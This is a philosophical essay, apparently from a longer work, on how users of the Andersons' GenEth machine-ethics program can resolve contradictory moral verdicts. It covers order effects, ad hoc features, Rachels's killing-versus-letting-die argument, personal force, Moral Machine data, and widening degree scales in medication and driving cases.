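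Paulo also distinguishes an inconsistency from a hard choice. During the occupation of Paris, a student asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother or join the Free French forces. The student saw strong reasons for each option but had not reached opposite verdicts on two similar cases, so there is nothing for consistency reasoning or GenEth's test to compare.

Paulo says that Campbell and Kumar treat the psychological evidence for their account as tentative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents the account as an optimistic response to evidence that our fast and slow ways of thinking clash. Kumar and May are also optimistic in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, which lists consistency reasoning as one of three forms of reasoning that can change attitudes and behaviour on issues such as charitable giving and eating meat.

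The Andersons modelled their approach on a different method, Rawls's reflective equilibrium. In their 2009 article, they cite an early version of it, his "Outline for a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951). There Rawls generalises from intuitions about particular cases, tests the result on further cases, and repeats this until principle and intuition agree. Someone who uses his method may give up a verdict because it conflicts with a principle that explains many other verdicts, even if no single case contradicts the verdict.

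GenEth departs from its model, reflective equilibrium, because it searches for a principle that fits every verdict. If a mistaken verdict contradicts no other case and no other clause covers it, the program gives it a clause of its own. A user who wants reflective equilibrium therefore has to read the principle and judge whether each clause is believable. If a clause rests on one strange case, the verdict in that case is worth rechecking.

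Rawls also screened verdicts before using them. In 1951 he admitted only those the judge felt certain about, had reached after looking into the facts, and did not stand to gain from. He also required them to be stable, meaning that competent judges gave the same answer at other times. The nurse's verdict on the rude patient would probably fail this screening before being compared with another case. Verdicts that pass can still conflict, but Paulo points out that the starting intuitions must be consistent, because otherwise we would not know what the principles have to fit.

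### Verdicts that depend on order and wording

Some contradictions arise only from the order in which someone considered the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested trained philosophers alongside two comparison groups and found order effects of similar size in all three. Philosophers could previously dismiss such findings because the participants were laypeople. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on a philosophy blog, hardly any experiments before the early 2010s had tested trained philosophers.

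*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) describes a larger experiment, with 497 participants who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two scenarios, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In both, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. Everyone rated Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other scenario was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

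| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Participants who rated Push and Switch equally | 24% | 45% |
| Participants who rated Drop and Switch equally | 46% | 70% |

Participants thought worse of Switch after seeing one of the other scenarios. Ratings of Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Mihailov (2023) notes that an action people usually accept can become unacceptable to them without any change in its relevant features.

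Philosophers were as susceptible as everyone else. Half of the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the scenario. They took about twice as long and were less likely to rate the two scenarios equally, but the order effect did not shrink. It was also no smaller among the 20% of philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues, or the 40% who said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the scenarios equally was 26% when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% among the other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are cautious about this last difference because it was not statistically significant.

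Some of the participants may have been reasoning consistently, so these verdicts are not necessarily noise. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may judge Switch more harshly because she sees no relevant difference between the cases. Participants who saw Switch first had nothing to compare it with when they rated it. The ratings are therefore better evidence of people's first verdicts than of what they would think after comparing both cases.

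After seeing both scenarios, participants answered questions about general principles. One was about the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to use a person's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the scenarios in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate their earlier result. There is strong evidence that order affects individual verdicts, but the evidence that it affects people's more general views is mixed. The effect on individual verdicts is the worrying one for GenEth, because the program builds its principles from those verdicts.

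The same experiment contained a clearer case of noise. Participants read about a disease expected to kill 800 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise would save nobody. A second version described the same outcomes by how many people would die. The researchers combined the answers with those to a similar story about a nuclear meltdown. On the first story they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% did when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

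The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that these answers could be rational, because readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the pattern would then have been just as strong in the second story participants read, and weaker among experts who knew that the numbers were meant exactly, but they found neither. If the numbers are exact, the two versions have the same outcomes, so there is no relevant difference between them to justify opposite verdicts.

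Looking for a new feature to separate two cases when one of the verdicts is mistaken can lead to a false principle. The doctrine of double effect treats Push and Drop alike, since both use a person's death as a means. Yet 60% of the non-philosophers who had seen Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had seen Drop. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that physical contact made Push seem worse than Switch, and that people then used the doctrine to justify judging the two cases differently. The difference in endorsement was smaller among philosophers and not statistically significant.

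GenEth's users enter cases one at a time, so the order of the cases may affect their verdicts. To check for this, they can judge the earlier case again after the later one, or give a colleague the same cases in reverse order.

### Disagreement between people

Two people who give opposite verdicts on the same case may each be consistent. Suppose one ethicist says the robot should respect the refusal in Case 2, where the medicine would bring a small benefit, and another says it should notify the overseer. If someone enters both verdicts into GenEth, the program finds a contradiction even if each ethicist is consistent. Adding a new feature would only hide their disagreement. It is therefore worth recording who gave each verdict and checking each person's verdicts for contradictions before combining them.

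We can ask both ethicists to describe Case 2 separately to find out whether they differ over features, degrees or relative weights, which Anderson and Anderson say their analysis can show. The second may list a feature that the first left out, such as the patient's earlier request that staff monitor his treatment. Or they may list the same features, but the second may think the medicine would help much more than the first does. A doctor might settle that disagreement. If their profiles are identical, they differ in how they weigh benefit against autonomy.

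This last diagnosis works by elimination, so it can be wrong. The second ethicist may have judged Case 2 just after a case in which a refusal led to disaster, or a feature that neither ethicist noticed may have influenced only one of them. Judging more cases would help to tell these explanations apart. Someone who really gives more weight to benefit should favour it both in other cases and when asked again a week later.

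### Using only cases on which ethicists agree

The Andersons avoid much of this difficulty by using only cases on which ethicists agree. In 2009, they gave three replies to the worry that ethicists might not agree on anything. The first is that most ethicists reject relativism, and consensus has emerged on many issues, such as the wrongness of slavery. The second is that describing the features of contentious dilemmas, and the intensity of each feature, may resolve them. The third is the rule, already mentioned, that machines should not act where ethicists disagree.

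The last reply is sensible as a limit on what machines may do, but consensus is much weaker as evidence that a verdict is correct. As the Andersons acknowledge, people did not always accept that slavery was wrong. A program that relied on the consensus of a slave-owning society would have treated verdicts in favour of slavery as correct.

People can also agree on verdicts that contradict each other. Most people share both of the starting intuitions in Singer's pair, so a rule that admits only widely shared verdicts would admit both. Brand Ballard (2003), in *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium*, notes that biomedical ethicists often assume that common morality is largely consistent. If it is not, he argues, reflective equilibrium may require them to revise more of it than they admit.

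Agreement can even come from the wording of a case. A panel of philosophers who read about the disease in terms of deaths would mostly choose the gamble, while one that read about lives saved would mostly reject it. Each panel could mistake its majority for evidence about the ethics of the case.

It is also hard to establish that a consensus exists. For their early medical program, the Andersons took the correct answers from a discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and said they believed that bioethicists agreed with those answers. They later made a more direct check by comparing GenEth's answers with those of ethicists. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, the vast majority of whom believed in moral expertise but differed over what it consists in. This gives some support to consulting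 ethicists, but it does not show which ones to consult.

In *Towards Moral Machines*, a 2021 discussion by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson explains an exception she has since made to the policy. She and Michael Anderson had opposed autonomous machines in domains that involve life-and-death decisions, because even ethicists disagree about how to weigh the factors. She now thinks driverless cars could follow the majority's view of what to do when someone may die, because they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers and the public may accept them only if it has a say.

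This may be a good argument for adopting the majority's verdicts, but it does not imply that they are correct, and she expects people to challenge them over time. A user should therefore keep such verdicts separate from those that ethicists endorse. A verdict adopted to win public acceptance may contradict one that ethicists believe even though nobody has made a mistake or overlooked a difference.

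### Signs that a verdict should change

A verdict is suspect if it changes when we reword the case or judge the cases in a different order. We have to test for this, because people's reports that their verdicts are stable are not reliable enough. Philosophers who said they had stable opinions about the boxcar cases were no less affected by order than the rest. If the verdict changes, it is better to leave the case out until the verdict settles than to describe the case in more detail.

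We should also be suspicious of a verdict that benefits the person who gives it. Excusing ourselves from helping the distant child saves us money, while nobody gains by holding that we must ruin our clothes at the pond. The convenient verdict may still be right, but we have reason to demand a better defence of it. The same caution applies in the nurse's case, where the only benefit is the satisfaction of getting back at a rude patient.

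Another sign that a verdict is mistaken is that the differences we already know about make the conflict worse, as in Unger's pair. Defending both verdicts there requires a new feature that outweighs more than thirty deaths. If each candidate looks irrelevant on its own, and something like the victims being out of sight can explain the weaker verdict, it is more reasonable to change that verdict than to keep searching.

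If we are more confident in one verdict, we can use that to decide which of the two to reconsider, but only after we ask where the confidence comes from. It can come from a vivid description or from affection for one of the people involved.

None of these signs appears in the original pair of cases, in which patients refuse their medicine. The judge gains nothing from either verdict, and the proposed difference fits the verdicts, since the robot should notify the overseer about the patient who would lose more. People also consider the size of the benefit whenever they decide how hard to press someone who declines help, so nobody invented it to rescue the verdicts. If the judge also reaches the same verdicts when the cases are presented in the opposite order, the user should keep both verdicts and change the description.

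## Adding a morally relevant feature

If we still hold both verdicts after checking them, we have to change how we describe the cases. In the medication dialogue, GenEth's user did this twice, adding respect for autonomy as a feature in Case 2 and interaction in Case 4.

### Autonomy and interaction

Case 2 initially failed GenEth's plausibility check because benefit was the only feature in its description, and the preferred action, leaving the patient alone, did worse on it. A wider range cannot fix this because, however large or small the user records the benefit to be, notifying does better on it as long as the medicine does the patient some good, and the differential stays negative. Anderson and Anderson built this reasoning into GenEth, so the program prompted the user for a new feature instead of offering a wider range, and the user supplied respect for autonomy.

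The reasoning also applies to longer lists of duties. If the preferred action does worse on every duty, no change of scale will help, so the user must add a feature or change the verdict. If the two actions tie on a duty that the case involves, a finer scale might still reveal a small advantage, so it is worth checking ties before adding a feature.

Case 4, in which the patient does not respond at all, contradicted Case 2. After GenEth reported this, the user decided that a further feature, interaction, was absent in Case 4. GenEth inferred a duty to maximise interaction, on which notifying scored +1 and not notifying −1. With interaction in fourth place, after harm, benefit and autonomy, the two actions now had these degrees:

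notify: (0, 1, −1, 1)

do not notify: (0, −1, 1, −1)

Subtracting them gives Case 4 the profile (0, 2, −2, 2).

### Scoring the earlier cases again

Adding a feature means giving every earlier case a value for it too. Leaving that value at zero is itself a judgement that the case does not involve the corresponding duty.

This is why the user had to go back and score autonomy in Case 1, where a patient refuses a medicine that would prevent harm. If the user had left that differential at zero, Cases 1 and 2 would have had the profiles (2, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 2), and a single-clause principle could have fitted both by requiring at least −1 on harm and at least −1 on autonomy. But if the robot later met the patient from Case 1 and scored his refusal correctly, the profile for notifying would be (2, 0, −2). This fails the autonomy requirement, so the principle would not support notifying anyone,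 even though the patient was about to come to harm.

The interaction scores for Case 2 matter as much as those for Case 4, which are the only ones Anderson and Anderson print. If both actions in Case 2 score zero because the patient has answered the robot, the profile for Case 2 becomes (0, −2, 2, 0). Its sum with Case 4 is then (0, 0, 0, 2), which removes the contradiction. But another user might reason that notifying the overseer always increases interaction, because the overseer will come and talk to the patient. Case 2 would then become (0, −2, 2, −2), the sum would be (0, 0, 0, 0), and the two verdicts would still contradict each other. The word "interaction" is ambiguous between these readings, so to separate the cases, the feature has to mean something like whether the patient has responded to anyone.

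Adding a feature can never create a contradiction if the old scores stay the same, because adding a place to two profiles leaves any positive number in their sum unchanged. GenEth's test therefore never counts against a new feature, however silly it is. But the feature begins to affect other cases. After the user added interaction, GenEth derived a clause, based only on Case 4, under which an advantage of 1 on interaction is enough to justify notifying, whatever the other duties favour.

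### Telling a relevant feature from an excuse

A feature is ad hoc if our only reason to believe in it is that it lets us keep two conflicting verdicts. The nurse who had the robot report a rude patient added an ad hoc feature when she introduced a duty to discourage rudeness.

We should at least be able to state the feature without naming the case. The rule "Notify the overseer if this is the patient in Case 4" separates the cases but gives no reason for treating them differently. However, this requirement excludes only the crudest excuses, since a determined user can always find a general description that happens to fit one patient, such as a bed number and a day of the week.

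A more informative test is whether the feature matters in other cases. If rudeness is a reason to notify the overseer, it should also be a reason when a rude patient turns down a second blanket, or takes her medicine while insulting the robot. If the nurse sees no reason to notify anyone in those cases, she probably does not believe in a duty to report rudeness. By this test, silence is a better candidate for a morally relevant feature. Suppose the robot says good morning to a patient who has no medicine due, and she does not answer. Most of us would want someone to look in on her.

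The feature should also have support independent of the two cases it reconciles. Respect for autonomy has plenty of such support. The Andersons' earlier medical program already included it as a duty, and when their new program, GenEth, arrived at the same duty, they treated the match as a first validation of GenEth.

This last requirement matters because an irrelevant feature can meet the other two. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, describes babies born with Down's syndrome, some of whom also had an intestinal obstruction. Parents and doctors sometimes decided not to have the obstruction removed and let the baby die, while babies with the syndrome and no obstruction lived. We can state the obstruction in general terms, and it made the same difference in many cases. But Rachels argues that it is irrelevant to whether a baby should live or die. The operation was not especially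 difficult, and the adults declined it because of the syndrome, which all these babies had. If such a baby's life is worth preserving, it cannot matter that she needs a simple operation. Anyone who thinks it is not worth preserving has no reason to care whether her intestines are blocked.

We should not demand too much prior support, though, because a real moral discovery may have little at first. Interaction has some support, since a patient's silence is an obvious reason for concern when she may be ill, but it has no long tradition in medical ethics. A sensible user would keep the feature and look for more cases that involve it before relying on a clause based on a single case.

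### Smith and Jones

Rachels's paper is better known for a way of testing whether a feature matters in itself. In 1973 the American Medical Association adopted a statement that condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. Rachels thought many people accept this distinction because they believe killing is worse than letting die. To test that belief, he wanted two cases that were exactly alike except that one involved killing and the other letting die. If the cases differed in any other way, we could not be confident which difference explained our reactions.

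Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He sneaks into the bathroom, drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones would also inherit a fortune if his own six-year-old cousin died. He enters the bathroom with the same plan, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones is ready to push the boy's head back under but doesn't need to, and he watches him drown.

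Rachels asks whether either man behaved better. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones's defence that he only stood there should carry at least some weight. Rachels thinks it carries none, and concludes that the "bare difference" between killing and letting die makes no moral difference. He explains that people believe otherwise because most killings they hear about are murders, often for gain, while the cases of letting die they hear about mainly involve doctors acting out of kindness. People therefore attribute to killing itself the badness of the motives that usually accompany it.

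We can test any proposed feature by changing it and holding everything else fixed. Cases 2 and 4 are nearly a matched pair, since the benefit is the same and only the patient's response differs. But the silent patient has also not refused anything, so we cannot conclude from this pair alone that silence is what matters.

A weakness of comparing Smith and Jones is that both men are prepared to murder a child for money, which may be so bad that we fail to notice a smaller difference between them. Similarly, two shouts beside a jet engine might seem equally loud even if one was louder.

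### A feature that matters in one pair and not in another

Even if killing and letting die are equally bad in the bathroom, they may not be equally bad in a hospital. Kagan (1988) raises this objection in *The additive fallacy* to arguments like Rachels's, which he calls contrast arguments. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, explains that on Kagan's view these arguments rely on the unstated assumption that value is additive, meaning that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. If each feature adds a fixed amount, a feature that adds nothing in one pair of cases adds nothing anywhere. But if one feature can affect how much another matters, we cannot draw this conclusion from a single pair.

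For example, suppose two delirious patients urgently need the same medicine, and one refuses it while the other doesn't object. The robot should notify the overseer about both, so the refusal makes no difference here. But a clear-headed patient's refusal does matter, so we can't infer from this case that refusals never do.

Derek Parfit gave a more controversial example from population ethics. He compared a group of well-off people with a larger group containing the same people plus others who are worse off but still have lives worth living. Parfit counted the larger group's inequality as a bad feature, yet he held that inequality produced merely by adding people "does not make the outcome worse". In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy asks how to read Parfit so that he does not contradict himself. If Parfit is right, inequality can be bad and still make no difference to this comparison.

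Brown replies that additivity itself is innocent and that the fallacy lies in a naive version of it. On the naive version, the value of two propositions together is the sum of their separate values:

*v*(*X* and *Y*) = *v*(*X*) + *v*(*Y*).

If *Y* is the same proposition as *X*, this gives *v*(*X*) = 2*v*(*X*), so *v*(*X*) = 0 and nothing has any value. The naive version fails because it counts some things twice. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both entail "she is virtuous or happy", and adding their values counts this shared part each time. Brown's corrected version counts only what the second proposition adds to the first:

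*v*(*X* and *Y*) = *v*(*X*) + *v*(not-*X* or *Y*).

This version is compatible with the view, which Brown takes from Kant, that happiness is better than unhappiness only for a virtuous person.

Brown's reply helps philosophers who believe value is additive, but not Rachels. A contrast argument about happiness works only if happiness makes the same difference with virtue as without it. The corrected rule does not imply this, so Kagan's warning about contrast arguments still applies.

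Rachels has a better defence. Someone who thinks the difference between killing and letting die matters in the hospital but not in the bathroom must explain why it matters there, and Rachels offers a separate argument that it doesn't. We object to causing a death because we regard death as a great evil. But anyone who approves of letting a particular patient die has already decided that death is no greater an evil for this patient than living on, so the usual objection to causing it does not apply. This argument does not rely on Smith and Jones, so a critic would have to dispute it on grounds other than the differences between the hospital and the bathroom.

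Kagan's objection is less damaging to someone adding a feature than to Rachels. The person adding a feature only needs to show that it matters in some cases, and one well-matched pair can be evidence of that. Showing that a feature never matters is much harder. GenEth's principles also do not add duties up, so a patient's refusal can decide a case where the benefit is small and make no difference where the patient will come to harm.

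### Personal force

Psychologists have used matched cases to find features that affect people's verdicts without their noticing. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley, as in the Switch scenario, but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Earlier research had suggested that physical contact with the victim explains part of the difference. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) proposed a different feature, personal force. An agent uses personal force when his own muscles generate the force that acts directly on the victim, whether he pushes with his hands or with a pole. Opening a trapdoor under the victim does not count, because gravity makes him fall.

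People recruited in public places in New York and Boston were each given one of four versions of the footbridge case and rated the action's acceptability on a nine-point scale.

| How the agent makes the man fall | Participants | Close to him | Touches him | Personal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him with his hands | 154 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pushes him with a pole | 72 | Yes | No | Yes |
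| Opens a trapdoor with a nearby switch | 160 | Yes | No | No |
| Opens a trapdoor with a remote switch | 82 | No | No | No |

Each version differs from the next in only one of the three features. Personal force, which separates the pole from the nearby switch, significantly lowered acceptability, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Touching the man and standing close to him had no significant effect. Another experiment, with 91 participants, replaced the trolley with an overloaded speedboat, from which the agent has to remove a passenger to save five swimmers. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), participants gave an average rating of 2.28 to pushing the passenger out by hand, 2.33 to pushing him out with an oar, and 3.3 to accelerating so that he fell off.

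In all these cases the agent harms the victim as a means to saving the others. Greene and colleagues next asked 366 people about cases that also varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect. In one, the agent has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a man off as a side effect. People found this as acceptable as diverting a trolley without touching anyone. Ratings fell only when the agent deliberately pushed the man out of the way.

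The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed earlier ratings of 19 dilemmas. When the harm was a means, personal force lowered the average rating from 3.58 to 2.92. When the harm was a side effect, the average was 4.25 without personal force and 4.53 with it, not a significant difference. Kagan warned about this situation. Anyone who had tested personal force only on side effects would have concluded that it does not matter to people.

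Personal force is not a complete explanation. Participants who expected the plan to go worse in real life than in the story rated it as less acceptable, so some may have been judging a riskier action than the one described, or may have invented the doubts afterwards. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations* (2017) cautions that personal force may be confounded with other features in the original series of dilemmas, especially whether the agent deflects an existing threat onto someone else. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) points out that people also react badly to firing a fake gun at someone, which doesn't involve pushing.

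Other features matter too. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, a 2014 study of a revised set of dilemmas, participants were more willing to sacrifice someone if their own life was at stake or if the victim would have died anyway. How personal force works is also uncertain. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020) describes its effect on verdicts as well supported, but examines whether it makes people more reluctant to harm, less eager to save the larger number, or both. *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (Xu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) examines the role of personal force in whether bystanders cooperate.

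### Finding features in a model's errors

Greene and colleagues could test personal force only because someone had thought of it. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) instead used the errors of a simple model to look for features it was missing. Their data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from over 200 countries decided whom a driverless car should kill. Of roughly forty million decisions, they used the 15,226,477 that involved a choice between two groups of pedestrians.

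Their simple model gave each kind of character a value and added up the values on each side. It subtracted a penalty if saving a group required the car to swerve, and another if the group was crossing illegally. The model predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly. A neural network, which could combine the same information in any way, eventually did better, so the simple model must have missed some patterns.

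In a big dataset, many of the largest gaps between the simple model's predictions and people's decisions are noise, and they can mislead a researcher who is choosing a feature to add. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four people and save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did so, which suggests that something was wrong with the data for the first. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model's predictions with those of the neural network, which had learned from all the dilemmas and was less likely to reproduce an odd result in a single dilemma.

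The two models differed most on dilemmas where the car had to hit either a person crossing illegally or an animal crossing legally. In one of these, the simple model predicted that 70% of participants would sacrifice the person, but only 30% did. In the simple model, the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers added a principle of saving humans over animals, then repeated the process with the remaining differences. After four rounds, the simple model predicted 76.8% of decisions, the same as the neural network. The improvement sounds small because the first model was already right about most dilemmas.

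One new feature treated criminals separately from other humans, because the principle of saving humans over animals made the model worse at predicting choices between criminals and animals. To check that this pattern was not an accident of the data, the researchers ran a preregistered experiment, specifying their predictions and analysis in advance. Participants chose between a dog and either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. They saved criminals at a rate 11% to 28% lower than the others, and all eighteen comparisons were statistically significant.

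Another finding poses a problem for any method that adds or subtracts scores. Suppose a car must hit either a girl or an old woman, and we add the same adult woman to each side. The added woman should cancel out, as she would in a profile. She mostly did, but when the girl's side was crossing illegally, participants penalised that side more if the adult was there. They seemed to excuse a child for crossing illegally, but not a child accompanied by an adult. In a second preregistered experiment, three of the four predicted differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons that should have shown no difference showed none. To represent this in GenEth's scheme, a user would need to add a feature such as responsibility for the illegal crossing.

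The computer located the errors, but people decided what the dilemmas had in common and named the new features. Agrawal and colleagues defend this step because a machine working alone may pick up meaningless patterns. GenEth's user has the same job when the program reports a contradiction and prompts for a feature.

### Why a predictive feature may not justify a verdict

A feature can improve predictions because many people share a prejudice. The Moral Machine's designers varied the characters' sex, fitness and social status, and the simple model became more accurate when Agrawal and colleagues included these features. That does not show that a car should hit the less fit pedestrian rather than the fitter one. Agrawal and colleagues also found that whether a character is a criminal affects people's choices across many cases. We can state this feature in general terms, but few of us would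 tell a man's family that the car hit him instead of a dog because he had once been convicted of theft.

Wide agreement also doesn't make a feature that predicts people's judgements morally relevant. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas and found the same general pattern of preferences in every country, although its strength varied. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study by Bago and colleagues in which people in all 45 countries favoured saving the greater number more strongly in the switch case than in the footbridge case. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, from 2025, notes that people in Eastern countries find such sacrifices less acceptable overall than people in Western countries do. If people in all these countries are reacting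 partly to the use of muscles, we still have to ask whether the use of muscles is morally relevant.

Greene and colleagues raise a problem for philosophers who accept the doctrine of double effect because it fits their intuitions. In their experiments, the distinction between means and side effects influenced judgements most when the agent also used personal force. Someone who trusts these intuitions therefore seems to have to treat both features as morally relevant. The researchers call personal force a "normatively ugly bride" for the doctrine. Hardly anyone would say that pushing a man to his death with a pole is wrong but dropping him through a trapdoor is fine because gravity, rather than the agent's muscles, moves him. A defender of the doctrine can reply that it has other support, but only if they have a separate argument for it, such as one that we must not use people as tools.

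When the feature that best explains two verdicts is one we would be embarrassed to give as a reason, we should doubt one of the verdicts. But sometimes the feature is a respectable reason. Criminal law, for example, often excuses children because they do not know that what they are doing is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues connect the leniency towards children with this principle, which long predates the Moral Machine data.

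An irrelevant feature may also accompany a relevant one. Perhaps people dislike personal force because someone who pushes a man to his death usually seems more callous than someone who pulls a lever. In that case, the description should include callousness rather than personal force. We could test this by comparing someone who pushes in tears, after looking for any other way to save the five, with someone who pulls the lever cheerfully.

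## Widening the range of degrees

Cases 2 and 3 differ in how much the medicine would help the patient who refuses it. The description already includes benefit, so the user has no new feature to add. But the description records a large benefit and a small one in the same way.

### Small and considerable benefits

Degrees of benefit originally ran only from −1 to +1. To separate slight comfort from the end of debilitating symptoms, the user widened the range to run from −2 to +2. In the dialogue that Anderson and Anderson printed in 2013, notifying then scores +2 on benefit in Case 3 and not notifying scores −2. The differential becomes 2 − (−2) = 4, and the two profiles no longer cancel out:

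(0, −2, 2) + (0, 4, −2) = (0, 2, 0).

The wider range also changes the meaning of a +1 score, which used to cover any benefit and now covers only a small one. The user therefore has to rescore any earlier case that involves a considerable benefit. The dialogue contained no such case, but suppose a patient refuses a medicine that would help her considerably, for religious reasons she has held all her life, and the user has decided that the robot should respect this. On the old scale her profile is (0, −2, 2), the same as in Case 2. If the user forgets to rescore her case, its conflict with Case 3 disappears along with Case 2's. With the correct score, her profile becomes (0, −4, 2), which still cancels Case 3 exactly, and the user has to look for another difference between the two patients.

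### What a wider range may change

A wider range of degrees may change how much better one action does on a duty, but not which action does better. Widening the range therefore could not resolve the contradiction involving Case 2 when benefit was the only duty in the description.

Within this limit, widening can separate any two verdicts, as long as each preferred action does better on at least one duty. We pick a duty that favours the preferred action in one case and raise that differential until it outweighs the other case's differential for the same duty, so that the sum of the two profiles contains a positive number. The arithmetic therefore limits widening ranges no more than it limits inventing features, and only the facts of the cases can show that a higher score is justified.

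For example, the descriptions of Cases 2 and 3 support widening the range for benefit rather than autonomy. They differ in how much the medicine would help, but both say only that the patient doesn't want it at that time, so nothing in them supports a higher score for one refusal. The user could still have separated the cases by widening autonomy. If the patient's refusal in Case 2 were especially firm, respecting it might score +2. His profile would become (0, −2, 3), and its sum with the original Case 3 would be (0, 0, 1). But this would have given the robot bad advice, because with Case 3 left at (0, 2, −2), it would have to notify the overseer about every patient who turned down a small benefit without special firmness.

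Widening the range to save a verdict may lead to another contradiction later, because clauses contain only minimums and so commit the user to verdicts on cases that have not come up yet. If the robot should notify in Case 3, it should also notify when the same kind of refusal would harm a patient even more. Suppose the user later says that the robot should leave alone a patient whose medicine would restore her sight, and scores the benefit at +3 and −3. Her profile is (0, −6, 2), and adding it to Case 3's profile gives (0, −2, 0), which is again a contradiction.

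### A scale fixed in advance

MedEthEx, the earlier program that advises health workers when patients refuse treatment, had five degrees from the start. In 2009, Anderson and Anderson explained that it needed them because forcing treatment on a patient violates his autonomy more than questioning a decision that is not fully his own, and because allowing great harm is worse than allowing some harm.

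They illustrated the scale with a patient who refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicine. The antibiotic would probably prevent complications, but these are unlikely to be severe, and he understands the consequences of refusing. Accepting his decision scores −1 on harm, −1 on benefit and +2 on autonomy. Trying again to persuade him scores +1, +1 and −1 on the same three duties. The doctor should accept the decision. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues had used a more serious version of the case, in which the infection will probably kill him. Accepting his decision then scores −2 on both harm and benefit, but the doctor should still accept it.

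The table compares both versions with three other refusals from the 2006 work.

| Refusal | Preferred action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Antibiotic to prevent milder complications, on religious grounds | Accept | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| Chemotherapy, by a patient who has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
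| Medicine for some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Surgery to remove a large facial growth, by a patient resigned to being an outcast | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The milder antibiotic case and the chemotherapy case involve the same degrees of harm and benefit, but they receive opposite verdicts because only the religious patient's decision is fully autonomous. Accepting the religious patient's decision scores +2 on autonomy, while accepting the cancer patient's scores only +1. If the scale had stopped at +1, the profiles would have been (−2, −2, 2) and (2, 2, −2), and the two verdicts would have contradicted each other.

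The virus and the facial growth have the same profiles as Case 2 and the rescored Case 3. A contradiction therefore led GenEth's user to a distinction that MedEthEx had contained from the beginning. GenEth's range for autonomy stayed at −1 to +1 because that was enough for its medication cases, but the religious patient we imagined earlier would need a wider range. If respecting her refusal scores +2, her profile becomes (0, −4, 3), and its sum with Case 3 is (0, 0, 1).

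If a scale is fixed in advance, users can score a case without knowing which score would make their verdicts consistent, but someone has to guess which distinctions will matter. In 2013, Anderson and Anderson said that assuming the duties and ranges beforehand had biased their earlier program's learning. However, a user who widens a range to resolve a contradiction already knows both verdicts, and may overestimate a benefit because a higher score would resolve it. One remedy is to have someone else do the scoring. For example, a doctor can estimate how much each medicine would help without knowing when the robot is supposed to notify anyone.

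### Speeding drivers

A wider range lets us record that one driver is speeding more than another, but it does not determine how fast a driver must be going before the car should take control. In a driving case that Anderson and Anderson published in 2014, a driver greatly exceeds the speed limit without apparent excuse, and the car should take control. Taking control scores +2 on keeping within the limit and leaving the driver alone scores −2, so the differential is 4. The differential on the driver's autonomy is −2, and the other three differentials are zero.

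The wider range was not needed to resolve a contradiction here. With scores of +1 and −1, this case still would not have conflicted with any of the other five, including the one in which a driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital. The car should leave that driver in control, but preventing harm already distinguishes the two cases. The larger numbers seem to be used only because the first driver is going much too fast.

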